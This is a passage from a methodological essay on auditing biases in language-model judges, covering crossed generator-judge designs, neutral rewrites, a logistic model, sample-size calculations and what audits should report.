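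The last check is less informative than it looks. For each pair of teachers, Wang and colleagues compared the changes in reward for the same answers and found correlations of 0.51 to 0.53. But every change in reward is a difference from the same original answer. Suppose the reward for each version is the answer's general quality plus a quirk of that version: $e_0$ for the original and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two rewrites. If the quirks are independent and equally variable,

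$$\operatorname{corr}(e_1 - e_0,\; e_2 - e_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The correlation would thus be about 0.5 even if the two teachers had nothing in common. Subtracting each teacher's own neutral rewrite instead of the original would avoid this.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts also varied with the teacher. On average, it preferred the version with the unwanted feature in 36% of comparisons when Claude Haiku 4.5 had written it, 30% for GPT-5 mini and 24% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Sonnet may favor Haiku's writing because the two models are related. Haiku may also have written fainter cues, which Sonnet would penalize less. Fainter cues would also explain why Haiku's versions raised the reward less than GPT-5 mini's did. A second comparison judge, unrelated to any of the teachers, would help distinguish these explanations.

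The audit gives good evidence that most of the ten biases don't depend on one teacher's habits. It can't show an effect of capability, because the three teachers are inexpensive models from different companies and may differ in style as much as in ability. Habits that all three share could also still affect the results. The original answers came from six open models, the smallest with only a billion parameters, so any teacher had plenty to improve. Without neutral rewrites, we don't know how often the teachers improved the answers.

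### Crossing generators with judges

In a crossed design, every judge reads every generator's texts. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test its software for auditing judges. Kimi K3 chose a fixed set of changes for each of three datasets. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max then each made those changes, and three judges evaluated the results. Some changes were harmless and should not have affected the verdict, while others damaged the answer or added a requirement it didn't meet, and should have lowered its score.

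Switching the generator altered the share of verdicts that flipped after harmless changes by only 0.5 points on average. The difference could be this small even if the choice of generator matters, for several reasons. Some of the harmless changes in the software's catalogue, such as swapping the order of two answers, are the same whichever model generates them. The measure also counts flips in both directions, so a generator that polishes answers and one that damages them could have the same score. A validation model had removed unsuitable texts beforehand, and both generators were strong.

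The choice of generator mattered more for the damaging changes, where the share that judges detected differed by 7.5 points on average. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of the damaging changes written by Qwen3.8-Max and 67.6% of those written by Kimi K3. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller judge, detected 10.0% and 9.2%. The gap between the two judges was 39 points with Qwen3.8-Max as the generator and 58 with Kimi K3, so an audit that uses a single generator can get even the difference between two judges wrong.

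### The full design

In a full comparison, teachers should only write the perturbations. The auditor fixes the list of biases, their definitions and the instructions in advance, so no teacher can produce a longer list by naming more biases or merging fewer duplicates. Ten biases would be enough if they range from a fake citation to a change of tone. For simple cues, the auditor should also use a rule to generate a version, because it shows how the judge reacts when only the cue has changed.

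A few of the cues should be ones that cannot reasonably matter, such as whether an answer starts with a vowel, which Reber and colleagues used to test double rewriting. Any effect of such a cue beyond chance is spurious, so the auditor can directly measure how much contamination each teacher causes. With real candidates, the auditor never knows the true effect and can only infer which biases are spurious. The auditor should also instruct the teacher to rewrite the answer thoroughly, since a teacher that changes only the first word has little opportunity to introduce other changes.

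The teachers should include at least three sizes from one model family. With only two sizes, any difference between the models looks like an effect of size. Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters would connect the results to the main BiasScope run, though an auditor who plans to use a newer family should test that one. The two GPT-OSS models could serve as a second, unrelated family. If smaller models cause more contamination in both families, capability is a plausible explanation. If this happens in only one family, the cause is more likely to be specific to particular models.

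The auditor also needs at least four judges, one related to each of the two teacher families and two unrelated to either. The judges should differ in ability, because a fault that misleads a weak judge may not affect a strong one.

Every teacher works on the same answer pairs and writes both neutral rewrites and rewrites with cues. With JudgeBench's 620 pairs, five teachers, ten biases and one set of neutral rewrites per teacher, this comes to 34,100 rewritten answers. Four judges reading each pair in both orders would give 272,800 verdicts. That is a lot for a small team, but BiasScope used almost 30,000 rewrites to test the 48 validated biases of its smallest judge alone.

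The auditor should measure each judge's baseline on the original pairs once, or average several runs, and use that same baseline for every teacher. Hassell and colleagues report a separate baseline for each generator, although the generator has no influence on the unmodified items. For GPT-5.6 Luna on one dataset, the baseline accuracy was 62% with one generator and 58% with the other. A difference of this size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the teacher.

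Discarding bad rewrites can also distort the comparison. A weak teacher will probably fail more often on difficult answers, so filtering would leave it with easier pairs than a strong teacher and remove the worst texts from the results. The auditor should first analyse every text, including the failures, and then repeat the analysis using only the pairs where every teacher passed the checks.

### A statistical model for the results

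Let $Y_{ijgb}$ be 1 if judge *j* picks the wrong answer in pair *i* after generator *g* has rewritten that answer for bias *b*, and 0 otherwise. A simple model for the probability of a mistake is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(Y_{ijgb}=1)=\alpha_j+u_i+\gamma_g+\kappa_{gj}+\beta_{jb}+\delta_{gb}.$$

The logit of a probability *p* is its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the original pairs, the last four terms are zero. For neutral rewrites, only $\beta_{jb}$ and $\delta_{gb}$ are zero. To separate the terms, the model also constrains $\kappa_{gj}$ to average zero over the judges for each generator, and $\delta_{gb}$ to average zero over the generators for each bias.

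| Term | Pattern in the results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, $\alpha_j$, and item, $u_i$ | A judge errs more on everything, or every judge errs on a certain pair | The judge's ability and the pair's difficulty |
| Judge by bias, $\beta_{jb}$ | The judge reacts to the cue whichever generator wrote it | A bias of the judge |
| Generator, $\gamma_g$ | All judges err more on one generator's texts, even the neutral ones | A habit of the generator, such as polish |
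| Generator by bias, $\delta_{gb}$ | All judges react more to a certain cue when one generator writes it | A stronger cue, or a side effect of the instruction |
| Generator by judge, $\kappa_{gj}$ | One judge errs more on one generator's texts | Kinship, if it happens only in related pairs |

An effect that all judges share does not necessarily come from the generator, because judges can have the same bias. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several judges on the perturbed answers that Ye and colleagues had released with CALM. Fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that writes out its answer. Rewriting answers in an angry tone changed 91% of GPT-5.6's verdicts when the model didn't reason first, and the figure was the same for the audited rewrites alone. The paper reasonably concludes that the reaction to tone is a real bias. The auditor should check whether an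 effect remains when the generator changes, and whether it also appears in the neutral rewrites.

Even if $\beta_{jb}$ is stable across teachers, it can include side effects of an instruction, such as extra length, that all the teachers share. Comparing their perturbations with ones generated by a rule or written by a person may reveal these side effects.

The auditor can split the kinship term $\kappa_{gj}$ into a part that applies to all related pairs and a remainder. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a similar term to study how nine models scored each other's answers. GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, so it is better to estimate kinship separately for each family. The study used human ratings of the same answers to separate favouritism from quality. In an audit, unrelated judges can provide that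 comparison because they read the same texts. The comparison would also catch preference leakage if the auditor knows which judges learned from which models.

A generator's habit matters less if the auditor only wants to rank judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of language model scores, distinguishes effects that shift all scores together from interactions that change their order. In this design, $\gamma_g$ shifts all the judges together, while $\kappa_{gj}$ can change which judge looks most biased. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a second generator recreate the flawed answers in their benchmark. The judges' accuracy depended on the generator, but their ranking mostly did not. The rank correlation between the generators was at least 0.84 for four of the conditions tested.

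*EvalDetectBench* (2026), another crossed experiment, also found little interaction. Models estimated how likely a conversation was to have come from a test. The model that generated the conversation explained 11% of the variation in these estimates, the model making the estimate 27%, and the interaction between them only 3%. If audits of bias behave similarly, most of a teacher's habits will show up with every judge. But recognising a test is a very different task, and the results for damaged mathematics answers in MAWILE suggest that the interaction can be large.

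The model leaves out the three-way interaction among judge, generator and bias. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends fitting several models of increasing complexity and checking how well each predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. If adding this interaction clearly improves the predictions, the auditor should report each combination separately instead of relying on averages.

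### From raw error rates to a verdict

The following example uses invented numbers for one bias, a preference for authority, and gives them in percentage points instead of log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple. Judges A and B both read texts by a small and a large teacher.

| | Judge A, small teacher | Judge A, large teacher | Judge B, small teacher | Judge B, large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
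| Error on original pairs (%) | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Error after neutral rewrites (%) | 41 | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Error after rewrites with the cue (%) | 45 | 51 | 31 | 35 |
| Rise over the originals (points) | 5 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Rise over the neutral rewrites (points) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue strength, from readers' ratings | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Estimated effect at full strength (points) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

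BiasScope's rule would find the bias in both judges with either teacher, because the error rate is always higher than on the originals. The large teacher would also seem to reveal much more bias than the small one.

The large teacher's neutral rewrites, which add no authority, raise both judges' error rates by 5 points, and the small teacher's raise them by 1 point. These increases come from how the teachers write, so the auditor subtracts them. Judge B then shows no effect from the cue, which means its apparent bias was spurious. Judge A still makes more mistakes when the cue is present, by 4 points with the small teacher and 6 with the large one. Dividing by the cue strength gives the same estimate for both teachers. The auditor can conclude that only judge A has the bias, and that the small teacher wrote weaker cues but distorted the results less.

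If the large teacher's neutral rewrites had raised the error rate of judge A, a related model, by 5 points and that of judge B by only 1, the auditor would have suspected that kinship caused the difference. But judge A might also be more sensitive to polished prose. To separate these explanations, the auditor could give the same texts to an unrelated judge about as accurate as judge A, or give judge A equally polished texts by an unrelated teacher.

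### How many answer pairs the comparison needs

Real results would be less tidy, because some verdicts change by chance. Let *q* be the share of pairs on which a judge's verdicts differ between two teachers' texts, and let *N* be the number of pairs. If the overall difference in error rates is small, its standard error is about

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}.$$

With verdicts differing on 20% of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, this is 1.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs

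$$N = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{q}{d^2}$$

pairs. For a gap of 2 points between teachers, that is about 3,900. The table gives rounded numbers for other cases.

| Verdicts that differ | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 4 points | Gap of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 2,000 | 490 | 220 |
| 20% of pairs | 3,900 | 980 | 440 |
| 30% of pairs | 5,900 | 1,500 | 650 |

With 620 pairs and verdicts differing on 20% of them, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more for one bias and one judge. The gaps between the two GPT-OSS teachers were slightly larger than that. If a teacher added 2 or 3 points of spurious bias, the auditor would usually miss it.

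Averaging over biases makes the comparison between two teachers more precise. Ten biases on 620 pairs give 6,200 comparisons, but these aren't independent because the same pairs recur. If the differences for one pair have a correlation of 0.1 across biases, the 6,200 comparisons are equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones. The result then describes the average gap between the teachers across biases, not the gap for any single bias.

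The shared neutral baseline then becomes the main limit on precision, so an auditor with money left should produce more sets of neutral rewrites before adding biases. Comparing two teachers after subtracting one neutral set from each takes up to twice as many pairs as the table shows.

Running the judge repeatedly on the same texts is usually a poor use of money. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to spend a budget on a safety test with 141 items. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and running everything eight times reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before choosing a design. In an audit, a pilot with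 100 pairs would also give a rough estimate of *q*.

More pairs can't compensate for too few teachers. Messing treats the items as a sample from a larger set but the models as deliberate choices, and that approach makes sense here too. With 50,000 pairs, an auditor could measure the difference between two particular teachers very precisely and still know little about weak teachers in general.

### Results that would confirm or refute the worry

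The worry about weak teachers would be justified if, in both families and with most judges:

- meaningless cues raise the error rate more when smaller models write them;
- neutral rewrites by smaller models raise the error rate more than those by larger models;
- some biases appear only with the smaller models, although readers find the cue just as strong in the larger models' texts.

The first result would be the most direct evidence. The third could also mean that the larger models hid a real bias by damaging or flagging the wrong answers. The auditor could check this by reading those texts.

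To refute the worry, an auditor would have to show that small and large teachers differ by less than a set margin, using an equivalence test like the one Xu and colleagues used for quality ratings. Dubois and colleagues mention 0.18 on the log-odds scale as a common margin. At an error rate of 40%, this is about 4 points, which is too wide when the average rise in BiasScope was 6.9 points. A margin of 2 points would be more useful. If there is no true difference between the teachers and verdicts differ on 20% of pairs, the auditor would need about 4,300 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

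Smaller teachers could pass this test and still produce weaker effects for real biases. If those effects match the larger teachers' after correction for cue strength, the smaller teachers cause the audit to underestimate real biases but don't add spurious ones.

If neutral rewrites by larger models instead raise the error rate more than those by smaller models, stronger teachers add more spurious biases, as in the example with judges A and B. If meaningless cues have the same effect with every teacher, capability makes no difference, but all the teachers contaminate the audit. A comparison limited to real biases would miss this contamination because the teachers would agree with each other.

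Contamination may also depend on the judge. If small teachers mislead only the weakest judges, they would be good enough for auditing a strong judge, as long as the auditor checks that the cues they write are strong enough.

### What an audit should report

Most audits will use one or two teachers, so readers need enough information to judge how much the choice mattered. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Usami and colleagues have proposed a "judge datasheet", a standard for reporting how an AI judge performs as a measuring instrument. An audit with perturbations should describe the generator in as much detail as the judge. In particular, it should report:

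- the exact versions and settings of all the models, and the full instructions for both the cues and the neutral rewrites;
- how the models are related, including the ones that wrote the original answers, checked the texts or supplied the judge's training data, as far as this is known;
- every candidate bias tested, including those that failed, and the rule for accepting one;
- the error rates on the original pairs, the neutral rewrites and the rewrites with the cue, separately for each judge and teacher;
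- how many verdicts changed in each direction, with confidence intervals for the differences;
- cue strength, answer drift and length for each teacher, and how many texts the auditor discarded;
- the rewritten texts and the verdicts themselves, so that others can run new judges on them.

With the last item, anyone could add a judge to the comparison without redoing the rewrites. Adding a teacher would require new rewrites but no new design.

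An auditor who can run only one teacher for the search can still use others to confirm the results, as Wang and colleagues did. A second teacher from an unrelated model family could rewrite the answers for the biases that passed and produce its own neutral rewrites. This would expose cases like the long bullet points, where a large effect depended on which model wrote the text, but it wouldn't recover biases that the first teacher missed. Without a second teacher, the auditor should describe each result as the effect of one model's rewrites on the judge, and report both the rise over that model's neutral rewrites and the rise over the originals.
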